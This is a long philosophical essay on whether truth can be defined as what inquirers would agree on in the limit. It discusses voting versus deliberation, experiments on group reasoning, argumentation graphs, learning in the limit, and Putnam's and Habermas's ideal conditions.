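Condorcet's theorem treats voters as random but biased towards the truth, and leaves out why they vote as they do. Including their reasons shows more exactly how a vote differs from an argument. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2022) identifies three ways in which voting fails to use evidence that a group already has. Its example has three pieces of evidence and three voters, whom we will call Ann, Ben and Clara. Ann has item 1, Ben has items 1 and 2, and Clara has item 3. Each voter adds up the weights of their own evidence, counting evidence for "yes" as positive and evidence for "no" as negative, and votes accordingly.

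Voting overcounts evidence that many people have. If item 1 has a weight of +2, item 2 of −1 and item 3 of −2, then Ann, who has only item 1, has a total of +2, and Ben, who has items 1 and 2, has +1. Both vote yes, and Clara votes no. Yes wins two to one because item 1 counts towards both yes votes, but the three items together add up to −1, which favours no.

Voting also counts everyone equally, however much they know. If the weights are changed to −1, +4 and −1, Ann and Clara have totals of −1 each and vote no. Ben has a total of +3 and votes yes but is outvoted, even though the evidence as a whole favours yes by +2, which is roughly what happened to Ruth.

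Voting also never combines pieces of evidence that are informative only together. Suppose item 1 is that the keystone of the bridge bears a carved anchor, and item 3 is a parish record showing that the mason who used the anchor as his mark was born in 1801. Neither fact alone indicates whether the bridge is older than 1800, but together they nearly settle the question. Ann and Ben know only about the keystone and Clara knows only about the mason, so none of their votes can reflect both facts until someone tells Clara about the anchor. Giving better-informed people more votes would not help, and neither would adding voters who each know only one of the two facts.

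Deliberation before a vote can reduce all three failures, because people who have heard one another's evidence can weigh it themselves. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, each person shares some of what they know and the others absorb some of what they hear. Their simulated groups usually vote better after deliberating, and discussion is especially good at correcting for unequal knowledge and combining pieces of evidence that belong together.

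Discussion can also do harm, and in this model it always does so by making the overcounting worse. If people share very little but readily absorb whatever they hear, one item may spread to everyone while the rest stay private. If that item is misleading, a group that would have voted correctly now votes wrongly, even though its members' combined evidence favours the right answer. The same happens if some kinds of evidence, such as vivid anecdotes, are much easier to pass on or take in than others, such as tables of figures. Harm is also possible when everyone starts with one item that nobody else has, since a vote then already counts every item exactly once and discussion can improve little. Condorcet in effect assumed this situation, which helps explain why people who start from his theorem tend to be suspicious of discussion.

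Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish between the opinion a group would form from its members' combined evidence and the "ideal" opinion, which also takes in evidence that nobody in the group has. Perfect discussion can bring a group to the first opinion, but in the basic model it cannot uncover new evidence. A group whose members have nothing left to add may therefore still be far from the limit of inquiry, and would have to gather new evidence to get closer.

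Even the ideal opinion can be wrong in their model. With five sources of evidence and the amount of noise they assume, it is right about 87 per cent of the time. The figure rises with the number of sources, and by the same formula it would be almost 99 per cent with twenty. Someone who accepts the convergence definition could fairly object that five sources are not all the evidence, and that final opinion means the opinion people would reach with no limit on the sources. But the final opinion is then very different from the result of any discussion that people could hold.

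### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority rule has another difficulty, which arises even when every voter is reliable. Three judges have to decide whether a builder owes his client damages. He owes them exactly when he signed a contract (P) and broke it (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

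Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts that there was a contract, a majority accepts that the builder broke it, and a majority rejects that both are true. If truth were whatever the majority accepts, both claims would be true and their conjunction false, which is a contradiction.

A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on P and on Q and drawing the conclusion from the results, or by voting only on whether the builder owes damages. These procedures give opposite verdicts here, and neither is always better. Suppose the judges are independent and each is 60 per cent reliable on P and on Q. If both are true, voting on the premises gives the right verdict about 42 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 30 per cent. If there was a contract but the builder kept to it, voting on the premises is right about 77 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion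 about 85 per cent. Perote-Peña and Piggins report that more general comparisons by other scholars broadly find the premise-based procedure better at finding the truth. Such comparisons make sense only if there is a fact about whether the builder owes damages that doesn't depend on the verdict of either procedure.

The convergence definition avoids the contradictions that majority rule can produce, so long as it requires everyone to agree. If each inquirer is consistent, the claims they all accept cannot contradict one another. But Liszka expects agreement only from most competent people. If a claim were true whenever nine inquirers in ten accepted it, contradictions could return. Ten people could each reject a different one of ten jointly inconsistent claims and accept the other nine. Every claim would then have 90 per cent support, but nobody would accept all ten. So a definition by near-unanimity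 shares this defect of majority rule, unless its defenders can explain why the dissenters do not count.

### Experiments with groups that talk

The contrast between voting and arguing also shows up in experiments. Psychologists often use the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people working alone get it wrong, often because they choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back.

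*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is a collection of 500 group conversations about this task, involving almost two thousand people. Each person first answered alone, then discussed the problem by text chat in a group of two to five, and then answered again. In 64 per cent of the groups, performance was better after the discussion, as the researchers note in *What makes you change your mind?* (2022). In 43.8 per cent of the groups that ended with at least one correct answer, nobody had found the right answer alone. Members of these groups found it by arguing, and no way of counting their original answers could have picked it out.

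Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested much larger groups at a science festival in eleven French towns. The 1,958 visitors formed 33 groups that averaged nearly sixty people. They sat in a grid, thought about a problem in silence for five minutes and then talked to their neighbors, writing down an answer every minute. In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people reply that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

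Before the discussion, 12 per cent of people had this right, and afterwards 84 per cent did. On a similar trick question about the price of a baguette, the figure rose from 41 to 91 per cent. Across the two puzzles, the correct answer had majority support in two of thirteen groups before discussion and in all thirteen afterwards. If people are right 12 per cent of the time, Condorcet's theorem predicts that the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong, and before the discussion it was. The few who had seen the argument then persuaded the others, as Ruth could have done with her contract.

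These puzzles suit discussion best because anyone can check the solution once somebody explains it. Discussion helped less with questions of fact. When people estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (there are 73), the average estimate of all six groups moved closer to the truth as they talked. When they estimated the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, individuals improved a great deal because those with wild guesses moved towards the middle, but the group average got no closer to the right number.

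In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true or false. In some sessions groups of five only voted, and in others they could chat for up to three minutes first. Overall, the groups that chatted made the right decision 60 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for those that only voted. Discussion raised accuracy from 22 to 44 per cent on statements that most people got wrong beforehand, but lowered it from 92 to 83 per cent on easy ones.

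The drop is surprising, because individual votes on the easy statements became slightly more accurate after a chat, rising from 77 to 81 per cent. By Condorcet's formula, five independent voters who are each right 77 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 92 per cent of the time, which is what the silent groups achieved. Five independent voters at 81 per cent should reach about 95 per cent, but the groups that chatted reached only 83, hardly more than one member alone. This is what we would expect if members tended to leave the chat with the same opinion, and so no longer cancelled out one another's mistakes. Burdea and Woon split the statements by difficulty only in an exploratory analysis, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction.

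Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it was already leaning. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they mildly approved of, and Americans, whom they mildly disliked. After the discussions they approved of de Gaulle more and disliked Americans more. One plausible reason is that people who lean the same way mostly think of arguments for the same side, so each of them hears new reasons for what they already believed and few against it. Followers of Peirce would not count this kind of agreement as final, since someone with the missing arguments could upset it. Habermas proposed rules of discussion partly to exclude such distortions.

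In all the experiments on reasoning and fact, the researchers could mark the answers against a standard that did not depend on the groups. Logic determines which cards to turn over, and the number of lifts is known. For politicians' claims, Burdea and Woon used the ratings of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, a less secure standard but still an outside one. Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation a worker should get for losing a little finger, but they drew no strong conclusions from the replies because they had no correct answer for comparison. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), which reanalyses the *DeliData* conversations, likewise leaves a classroom debate on the ethics of using AI in hiring out of its main tests, because a consensus about ethics could not be scored as correct or incorrect.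 On the convergence definition, the finger question may well have a correct answer, namely whatever answer would survive all argument. But nobody has that answer, so researchers could measure whether discussion brings people closer to one another, but not whether it brings them closer to the truth.

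## What "the limit" and "all arguments exhausted" can mean

Peirce borrowed the word "limit" from mathematics, where it has an exact meaning. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on has the limit 1 because, however small a margin we choose, every number after some point lies within that margin of 1. None of the numbers is 1, and the sequence has no last member.

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine objected that a series of theories cannot have a limit. A limit depends on some things being nearer to it than others, and nearness, in the words Legg quotes, is "defined for numbers and not for theories". A length of 2.02 metres is nearer to 2.03 metres than 2.00 metres is. But nobody has defined a distance between the theory that light is a wave and the theory that it is a stream of particles, so it is unclear what it would mean for theories to approach a limit.

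### Nearness between theories

One reply is that the number approaching a limit is the probability that a claim is correct. Robert Almeder read Peirce this way, with the probability of a true claim approaching 1 as inquiry goes on. But Peirce refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses. As Liszka points out, he thought a probability measures how often a kind of inference leads to the right result, not how likely a particular conclusion is. The reply also fails as a definition of truth. If "correct" means "true", the definition is circular. If the probability is only the inquirers' confidence, it can approach 1 for a false claim, as the four people's confidence in "two metres" would if they kept measuring with their stretched tape.

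Peter Skagestad conceded to Quine that the idea of a limit is vague, but thought this an advantage. In a mature science it has a clear sense, because larger samples make it as probable as we like that a measurement of the speed of light falls within a chosen margin. Less developed sciences can use it loosely until they have quantities to measure. This fairly describes how scientists use the idea, but a definition of truth must also cover "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" now, whether or not history ever becomes more quantitative.

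Liszka replies that Quine attacked something Peirce never said. On Liszka's reading, testing by induction approximates to the truth, but the theories it tests need not converge on anything, and a good test may throw out a whole line of them. That seems right about Peirce, but it doesn't help much with defining truth. Outside measurement, a test leads people to keep a claim or drop it, and Liszka doesn't explain how a series of such results has a limit. Misak avoids the difficulty by giving up approximation and relying on lasting agreement.

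Legg tries to say what it means for one theory to be nearer the truth than another. Nobody can measure how far a theory is from the truth, but scientists often judge that one is nearer than another. If two theories differ only in that one has an extra hypothesis, and that hypothesis successfully predicts something new, she counts the theory with it as nearer. By the science of its day, the Copernican theory made false predictions, such as that Mercury and Venus should appear to change size appreciably during the year. It won followers in the sixteenth century anyway because its true predictions were so novel, and Galileo and Kepler later removed the false ones.

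Legg doesn't penalize a theory for its false predictions, because weighing them against the true ones would mean counting predictions, which Peirce thought made no sense. Karl Popper had earlier proposed a definition that does penalize falsehoods. It says that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false ones and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that on this definition no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another false theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains. Suppose a table is made of oak and is 2.03 metres long. One theory says it is 2.00 metres long, and another says it is 2.00 metres long and made of oak. The second theory seems better because it adds a truth. But it also implies "the table is 2.00 metres long and made of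 oak", which is false and which the first theory does not imply. Adding a true consequence to a false theory always adds a false one in this way, and removing a false consequence always removes a true one.

Legg's proposal escapes the proof, but it is very easy to satisfy. Adding "the table is made of oak and the moon is hollow" would also count as bringing the theory nearer to the truth, because part of the addition makes a successful prediction. Legg asks what we lose by saying so, since future inquiry can remove the error. We may lose little in practice, but a series of improvements need not have the truth as its limit. Each of the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on is nearer to 2 than the one before, yet all of them are more than 1 away from 2. Similarly, each theory in a series could be nearer to the truth than the one before while all of them stayed far from it.

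There may be other ways to supply the missing measure. *Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth* (1998) argues that "nearer than" can be defined for theories with materials from Quine's own account of knowledge, so Quine must give up either that account or this objection. But a definition of truth cannot rely on most existing work on closeness to the truth, because that work takes the truth as given and asks how far a theory is from it.

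### Acceptance that lasts

A 1905 passage by Peirce, which Liszka quotes, contains a better answer. In it, Peirce explains what it means for a ratio to have a value in the long run. The ratios in the series keep swinging above and below that value forever, but for any other value there is "some place in the succession beyond which" the ratios are all greater than it, or all less. This explanation uses only "greater" and "less", with no measure of distance.

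Suppose someone keeps a running tally of draws from the earlier urn, in which 30 per cent of the balls are red. The answer to "Is the share of red so far above 29 per cent?" may change many times in the first few hundred draws, but eventually it stays yes. For 31 per cent, it eventually stays no. The limit of the series can thus be defined by many yes-or-no questions, almost all of which eventually get a lasting answer. People can also answer yes or no to a theory, even if theories cannot be nearer to or further from one another.

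Stable acceptance, a yes that never changes again, is a limit in the ordinary mathematical sense. We can define the distance between two verdicts as 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. A verdict within half a unit of "accept" must then be "accept", so a sequence of verdicts has "accept" as its limit exactly when every verdict from some stage onwards is "accept". Quine asked for a measure of nearness, and this one, though extremely crude, is enough to define the limit.

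Approximation is still possible. Suppose better and better instruments give the table's length as 2.03 metres, then 2.031, then 2.0312, and so on without end. Inquirers never settle on an exact figure, but from an early stage they permanently accept that the table is between 2.03 and 2.04 metres long.

Stable acceptance in one course of inquiry is still too weak to define truth. If the village history society never opens the county archive, its members will accept the guidebook's date of 1790 at every stage they actually reach, even if the archive would have refuted it. The convergence definition therefore requires that nothing further *would* make inquirers give the claim up, whichever way the inquiry went. Crispin Wright's idea of superassertibility is similar.

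Nolt (2008), in *Truth as an Epistemic Ideal*, uses the logician Saul Kripke's models to criticise the general idea that truth is warrant which has become fixed. In these models inquiry can branch, so what people know at one stage may grow in different directions. This raises a problem when getting one piece of evidence means giving up another. Suppose a single fragment of the bridge's original mortar survives, and two laboratories each need to dissolve all of it to date it. One test would give 1790 and the other 1823. After either test, nothing anyone could still discover would overturn the result, so the lasting verdict depends on which laboratory gets the fragment. No possible course of inquiry produces both results, although "all the evidence" is meant to include both.

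### A stage for each question, or one stage for all

Legg argues that a follower of Peirce needs to claim only that each question gets its answer at some time. This is weaker than claiming that there will be a time when every question has an answer, which is how people often imagine the limit of inquiry. If the history society had an endless list of questions and answered one a week, in order, every question would eventually get an answer, but the society would never finish the list.

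The distinction bears on an objection by Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who thought pragmatists should stop trying to say what truth is. He wrote that there can be no ideal audience whose agreement would guarantee truth, "any more than there can be a largest integer". He is right that there is no last audience, since after any group has considered a claim, another could bring a new argument. But a claim can be stably accepted without a last audience, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … has a limit without a last member. Legg makes a similar reply using integral calculus, in which an infinite sum can yield a finite area.

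Rorty's point does undermine the usual wording of the definition, including the phrase "all who examined it with all the evidence and arguments". If the arguments never end, nobody could have heard them all, so the phrase describes no possible audience. Defenders of the definition should read the phrase as shorthand for acceptance that would survive each further argument, however many arguments people had already heard. Rorty adds that we could never tell that a belief had reached this condition, so aiming at truth gives us nothing to do beyond justifying our beliefs to one another. This is a serious objection to the idea's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

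Mark Johnston's objection relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. Gödel and his successors proved that some sentence of arithmetic is then neither provable nor refutable in the theory. Johnston assumes that at the limit of inquiry there is an ideal theory from which every truth follows. But if this theory includes arithmetic, some arithmetical truths do not follow from it, so truth cannot be the same as following from the ideal theory.

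Legg replies that Peirce needs every truth to belong to the final opinion, not to be provable from it, and that the inquirers need never hold one theory containing all their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the set of all truths is a legitimate set, even though nobody can list axioms for it. The convergence definition therefore does not need Johnston's ideal theory.

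That does not fully answer the objection. Suppose the inquirers follow a fixed mechanical procedure and never retract anything. A machine could then list everything they will ever accept, so Gödel's theorem applies to the whole collection, even though their answers are spread over endless time and nobody ever holds them all at once.

Letting the inquirers change their minds does make a difference. In 1965 Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied procedures that can revise an answer as long as it eventually stops changing. Gödel's unprovable sentence amounts to the claim that no number has a certain property, and anyone can calculate whether a given number has it. Inquirers can accept the sentence provisionally, check the numbers one by one, and drop it if they find an exception. If the theory is consistent, they will never find one, so they will go on accepting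 the sentence without ever having proved it.

But even these procedures cannot reach a correct lasting verdict on every sentence of arithmetic. A definition of truth by convergence must therefore either suppose that ideal inquirers reason in ways no mechanical procedure could reproduce, or allow that some sentences of arithmetic have no truth value. This is what remains of Johnston's objection, and it is a difficulty only for people who think the inquirers are in effect machines, or who are unwilling to give up any arithmetical truth.

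### When arguments defeat one another

A stage of inquiry includes arguments as well as evidence, and an argument can lose its force when someone rebuts it and regain it when someone rebuts the rebuttal. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung formalized this in 1995 with a graph in which each dot is an argument and each arrow shows one argument attacking another. The graph leaves out everything else about the arguments. Two natural rules are that we accept an argument exactly when we reject everything that attacks it, and reject an argument exactly when we accept something that attacks it.

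In the case of Ruth's bridge, argument A is that the bridge dates from after 1800, because a mason contracted to build it in 1823. Argument B attacks A by saying that the contract is for rebuilding an older bridge. Argument C attacks B by pointing to a survey of 1815 that shows no bridge there. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it, reject B and accept A again. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) sets out the general procedure. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those that the accepted arguments defend against every attacker, and repeats. Every argument graph has exactly one such result, called the grounded extension. For a short chain like Ruth's, "all arguments exhausted" means that the procedure has stopped because another step would change nothing.

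The procedure cannot start if every argument is attacked. Suppose one forecaster's report is a reason to think that it will be dry in London today, and another's is a reason to think that it will be wet. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Accepting the dry forecast and rejecting the wet one would satisfy the two rules, but so would the reverse. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) calls an outcome stable if the accepted arguments do not attack one another and together attack all the others. Under this definition, a graph may have one stable outcome, several or none. A new argument, such as that the first forecaster has the better record, would break the tie. If no such argument can be found, ideal inquirers would accept neither forecast. On the convergence definition, it would then be neither true that London is dry today nor true that it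 is wet, although anyone there could find out by looking out of the window. We should conclude that the inquirers did not have all the evidence.

A third possibility is an endless chain, in which B attacks A, C attacks B, D attacks C, and so on forever. If the arguments arrive one at a time, the verdict on A flips at every step and never settles. Looking at the whole chain at once doesn't settle it either, because every argument has an attacker and so the grounded extension is empty. Again there are two stable outcomes, one accepting A, C, E and so on, and the other accepting B, D, F and so on. The chain has two outcomes even though it has no loops, whereas a finite graph without loops always has exactly one.

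*On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) points out that formal systems of argument can generate infinitely many arguments from a finite set of rules. People run out of things to say, however, and it is an open question whether any real dispute between competent and honest people continues without end.

The history of a debate does not always show what it would look like once all arguments were exhausted. A's standing can shift back and forth in the same way in the endless chain and in a debate where critics keep raising new objections to A itself, and someone answers each one conclusively before the next appears.

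| Stage | Endless chain | Endless objections | Verdict on A in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | accept |
| 1 | B attacks A | B attacks A | reject |
| 2 | C attacks B | C attacks B | accept |
| 3 | D attacks C | D attacks A | reject |
| 4 | E attacks D | E attacks D | accept |

The verdicts are the same at every stage, but the complete graphs are different. In the endless chain, nothing is ever settled. In the other debate, nothing attacks the replies C, E and so on, so we accept them all, reject every objection and accept A. Each objection to A is answered at some stage, but there is no stage by which all of them are answered. A therefore meets the standard "accepted once all the arguments are in" but not the standard "accepted from some stage onwards". Someone whose theory attracts a new mistaken objection every year would be right by the first standard, but not by the second if everybody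 suspended judgement until each objection was answered. Sensible inquirers would notice that the objections always fail and stop giving A up each time, but they would then be relying on a judgement about the objections' track record as well as on the arguments in the graph.

### Pollock's ideal warrant

The American philosopher John Pollock studied the same problem for the individual reasoner. Much good reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can defeat it without showing that any premise was false. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a wall looks grey to me, so I believe it is grey. If I learn that it would look grey in this light even if it were white, I lose my reason for the belief, though the wall still looks grey.

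Pollock distinguished what a person is justified in believing, given the reasoning they have done so far, from what is ideally warranted. Roughly, a conclusion is ideally warranted if it would be undefeated once the person had constructed every relevant argument and considered them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System* gives the rules for marking arguments as defeated or undefeated. An argument is undefeated only if every step it rests on is undefeated and everything that would defeat it is defeated. Where the rules allow more than one complete marking, a conclusion must be undefeated in all of them. The argument about Ruth's bridge, with its chain of three, passes this test, but the two weather forecasts and A in the endless chain fail it.

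Ideal warrant is a good account of what "all the arguments" could mean, but it idealises only reasoning. The eight villagers who have only the guidebook could think for a thousand years, and the date of 1790 would still be ideally warranted for them. They would need to go to the archive to find evidence against it. The convergence definition therefore also requires that no further observation would defeat the conclusion, which raises the harder questions about lost evidence.

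### When nobody could coherently challenge a claim

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose a test of truth based on argument alone. Under this test, a claim is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to it, where a challenge is a reason to reject the claim. Their project is to train language models to debate, and the test describes what a perfect debating machine would look for. They offer it as a way to search for truth, not as an account of what truth is.

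For example, suppose I think my keys are on the ledge. The only coherent challenge is that the ledge has no keys on it, so by looking I check both whether the claim matches the facts and whether anything counts against it. But the two may not always go together. Bricman and colleagues consider it obvious that a true claim faces no coherent challenge, because an undefeatable challenge is by definition a reason why the claim is false. The converse, that a claim with no coherent challenge is true, is a much stronger claim.

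Bricman and colleagues derive a surprising consequence from the converse, which implies that if a claim is not true, there is a coherent challenge to it. A challenge to a claim is a reason to accept its denial, and it is a sufficient reason if it has survived an exhaustive search for challenges to it. So whenever the denial of a claim is true, there is a sufficient reason to accept that denial. Since any claim can be put as the denial of another, there is a sufficient reason to accept every truth. Bricman and colleagues identify this with Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, that everything has an explanation.

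The derivation is valid if we grant the assumption that a claim or its denial is always true, but the last identification is doubtful because a reason to accept a claim is different from an explanation of why it is true. Suppose an atom decays at noon and, as many physicists believe, nothing explains why it decayed then rather than at one o'clock. A Geiger counter's click would be an excellent reason to accept that it decayed at noon. In that case Leibniz's principle would be false, but the test of no coherent challenge would still work.

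The same confusion weakens their defence of the test. They cite experiments by Partington, Vesga and Nichols, who found that people expect every fact to have an explanation, including facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. But the participants expected an explanation "even if we cannot know it", so the finding doesn't support the idea that there is always a reason inquirers could find. Bricman and colleagues also borrow a challenge from the philosopher Michael Della Rocca, who asks those who think some facts lack explanations for a principled way to say which ones. If the question is which facts lack reasons to accept them, an obvious candidate answer is those that have left no trace.

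The test also works only if arguments on the two sides never end in a draw. If an exhaustive search left the wet forecast and the dry forecast attacking each other, each claim would face an undefeated challenge, and the test would count neither as true. In the endless chain, it isn't even clear how to apply the test, since each challenge faces another challenge. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that some debates might never halt. If arguments are strings of characters from a fixed alphabet, we could list them all and examine each in turn, but there would always be more to examine. We might find a coherent challenge, but we could never establish by searching this way that there was none.

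### What a method can settle in the limit

Putnam, Gold and the philosopher Kevin Kelly studied which questions a method of inquiry can be sure of answering correctly in the long run. Looking for challenges one after another is one case of this general problem. Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* uses the example of whether all ravens are black. Ravens turn up one at a time, and after each one the method answers yes, answers no or suspends judgement. Lin assumes that if there is a raven that isn't black, it will eventually turn up.

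No method for deciding whether all ravens are black is sure to be right after some fixed number of observations. Even if the first million ravens are black, the next may be white. But a method can guarantee an answer that is eventually correct and stays correct. An inquirer can answer yes as long as every raven so far has been black, and no forever once one is not. This answer is right from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise becomes right when the first exception appears. How many observations this takes depends on what the world is like. If all ravens are black, nobody ever knows that the matter is settled, because an exception might always turn up.

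The philosopher Rudolf Carnap complained that a guarantee about the long run places no limits on what people believe now. A method for judging whether all ravens are black could output "no" after the first thousand black ravens, switch to "yes" later and still be right in the end. Lin's answer, developed from Putnam's work, is to require also that a method never abandon the truth once it has reached it. Suppose a method outputs "no" after a thousand black ravens. If black ravens keep coming, it must at some point switch to "yes", or it would be wrong forever in a world where all ravens are black. But if a white raven turns up just after the switch, "no" was correct all along, and the method abandoned the truth by switching. So a method that meets both requirements must never output "no" while all the ravens so far have been black.

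Some questions are beyond even this weaker kind of guarantee. Suppose that someone tosses a coin forever, and we ask whether it will land heads infinitely often. An adversary who chooses the results can defeat any method of answering. The adversary gives tails until the method outputs "no", which it must eventually do, since otherwise it would be wrong if tails continued forever. The adversary then gives heads until the method outputs "yes", which it must do for the same reason, and then goes back to tails. In this run the coin lands heads infinitely often, but the method keeps changing its answer and never settles on yes. So no method settles the question on every possible run of data. But someone who knows that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent can answer yes at once and will be right with probability 1.

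Questions about long-run frequencies have the same difficulty. Suppose we ask whether the share of heads approaches one half. The adversary can alternate heads and tails until the method returns yes, then give only heads until it returns no, and so on. Peirce explained probability in terms of such long-run shares. His guarantee that sampling will find them depends on assuming, as the law of large numbers does, that the draws are random and independent, so it doesn't hold for every possible series of results.

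Lin separates this work from any definition of truth, and warns that if truth were whatever the scientific method converges to, it would be trivial to say that the method converges to the truth. In the raven example, we can prove that one method is better than another only because we specify the right answer in each possible world before any method starts. If truth were simply what a method converged on, a perverse method that settled on "not all ravens are black" in a world of black ravens would also have converged on the truth.

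A defender of the convergence definition might reply that truth depends on what the best method would settle on. The coin is the hardest case for this reply. In the adversary's run, the best method never settles, so by the definition it is not true that the coin lands heads infinitely often, even though it does. Always saying yes would be right about this run but wrong about others, and we could choose that method for this run only if we already knew the answer. A defender may say that real coins wear out, that nobody has an endless series of tosses, and that we understand claims about endless tosses less well than we think. Peirce's view of 1905 implies that the question has no true answer, which is easier to believe about an imaginary coin than about the number of leaves on a tree that someone has since burned.

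## Ideal conditions: Putnam, Habermas and Wright

Even people who use the best methods of inquiry may agree on something false if they are frightened, biased or short of time. Anyone who defines truth by agreement must therefore say under what conditions agreement counts. Jürgen Habermas, Hilary Putnam and Crispin Wright each gave an answer between 1973 and 1992.

Suppose every heart specialist accepts that a certain drug reduces deaths after a heart attack. They have good reasons, since patients with irregular heartbeats die more often and the drug makes heartbeats regular. Then a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to the drug and 1,000 to a placebo, and 60 patients die on the drug compared with 30 on the placebo. Something similar happened in 1989, when the organisers of a trial withdrew two such drugs early because too many of the patients taking them were dying. A good theory of truth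 should imply that the specialists' claim was false before the trial, even though they all accepted it.

### Putnam's good enough conditions

Putnam set out his version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), as part of a position he called internal realism. Sankey, in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, describes the view Putnam was attacking, which he called metaphysical realism. On that view the world consists of a fixed collection of objects independent of our minds, exactly one complete description of it is true, and truth is correspondence. Putnam objected that nobody can step outside human thought to compare our descriptions with the world. He concluded that truth is "some sort of (idealized) rational acceptability", which gives this definition:

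*A claim is true if and only if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions.*

Putnam needed to appeal to ideal conditions because what people can reasonably accept changes. Sankey recalls Putnam's example that it may once have been rational to accept that the earth is flat, although the earth has not changed shape. Putnam compared ideal conditions to the frictionless surfaces of physics. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, quotes him as adding that we cannot attain them, or even be certain that we have come close enough.

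Many readers took Putnam to be imagining a finished science in which people could settle every question. Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, denied that he had ever thought such a thing possible, because we can verify some claims only by failing to verify others. If inquirers established that nobody will ever find out whether a certain claim is true, they could not also have found out whether it is true. He meant something much more local. Ideal conditions for judging "There is a chair in my study" are to be in the study with the lights on, with good eyesight and a clear head, free of drugs and hypnosis, and to look. He then dropped the word "ideal" as a metaphor and spoke of better and worse situations for judging particular claims. His view became:

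*A claim is true if and only if people would be justified in accepting it in conditions good enough for judging that claim.*

Wright finds Putnam's argument against a single ideal situation unconvincing because it assumes that the claim nobody can settle is either true or false. People who tie truth to what inquirers could settle need not accept that assumption, and Peirce did not accept it in 1905. Even if the argument fails, the local version is easier to work with, since we can say what it takes to judge whether there is a chair in a room, but nobody can describe a finished science.

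Putnam's inquirers need not form a community, because one person who looks carefully is enough to settle whether there is a chair. His conditions exclude sources of distortion such as hypnosis, confusion and poor light, and they allow as much time as the claim requires. For the drug, they would include a large trial that assigns patients at random, with doctors who do not know which treatment each patient is taking and analysts who do not profit from the result. The specialists did not meet these conditions, so on Putnam's definition their agreement did not make the claim true.

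That is the verdict we wanted, but before the trial the specialists would have written a different list, because they thought watching the patients' heartbeats was enough. People can be as wrong about what counts as good conditions as about anything else, so the list has to contain what is in fact needed, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Folina (1995) argues that ideal conditions do not fit Putnam's account of meaning, on which people understand a claim by knowing when they may assert it. Speakers learn this in ordinary conditions, so it is hard to see how they could understand conditions that nobody has ever been in. The local version reduces this difficulty, since most people have been in good conditions for checking an ordinary claim, such as whether there is a chair in a well-lit room.

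### Habermas's ideal speech situation

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) came to the subject through the study of society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* places him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a German tradition of social criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces his ideal of communication to his early work on European salons, where he found the idea of critical discussion among equals, open to all and free of social and economic pressure. The salons probably never fully achieved this.

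In his 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"), Habermas argued that a person who asserts something undertakes to defend it with reasons if anyone challenges it. The reasons have to be good enough to convince everyone who could join the discussion, including people who are absent. A set of lecture slides, *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, puts the theory in one line, on which the true sentences are exactly those that people can successfully defend in a rational discussion. More fully:

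*A claim is true if and only if everyone who could take part in discussing it would agree to it in an ideal speech situation.*

Habermas needed the last phrase because people can also agree out of fear or ignorance. The Marxism Research Network explains that once somebody questions a claim to truth, the participants cannot accurately tell whether their consensus is a true or a false one. A second discussion to settle this would be open to the same doubt. Habermas therefore described the form that a discussion must have for its result to count. In an ideal speech situation, everyone has an equal chance:

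1. to open a discussion and keep it going, by speaking and replying, asking and answering;
2. to offer interpretations, assertions, explanations and justifications, and to question anyone else's, so that no assumption escapes criticism for good;
3. to express attitudes, feelings and wishes, so that the participants are open with one another and do not deceive themselves;
4. to give orders and refuse them, to permit and forbid, and to make promises and call others to account, so that nobody has privileges over the rest.

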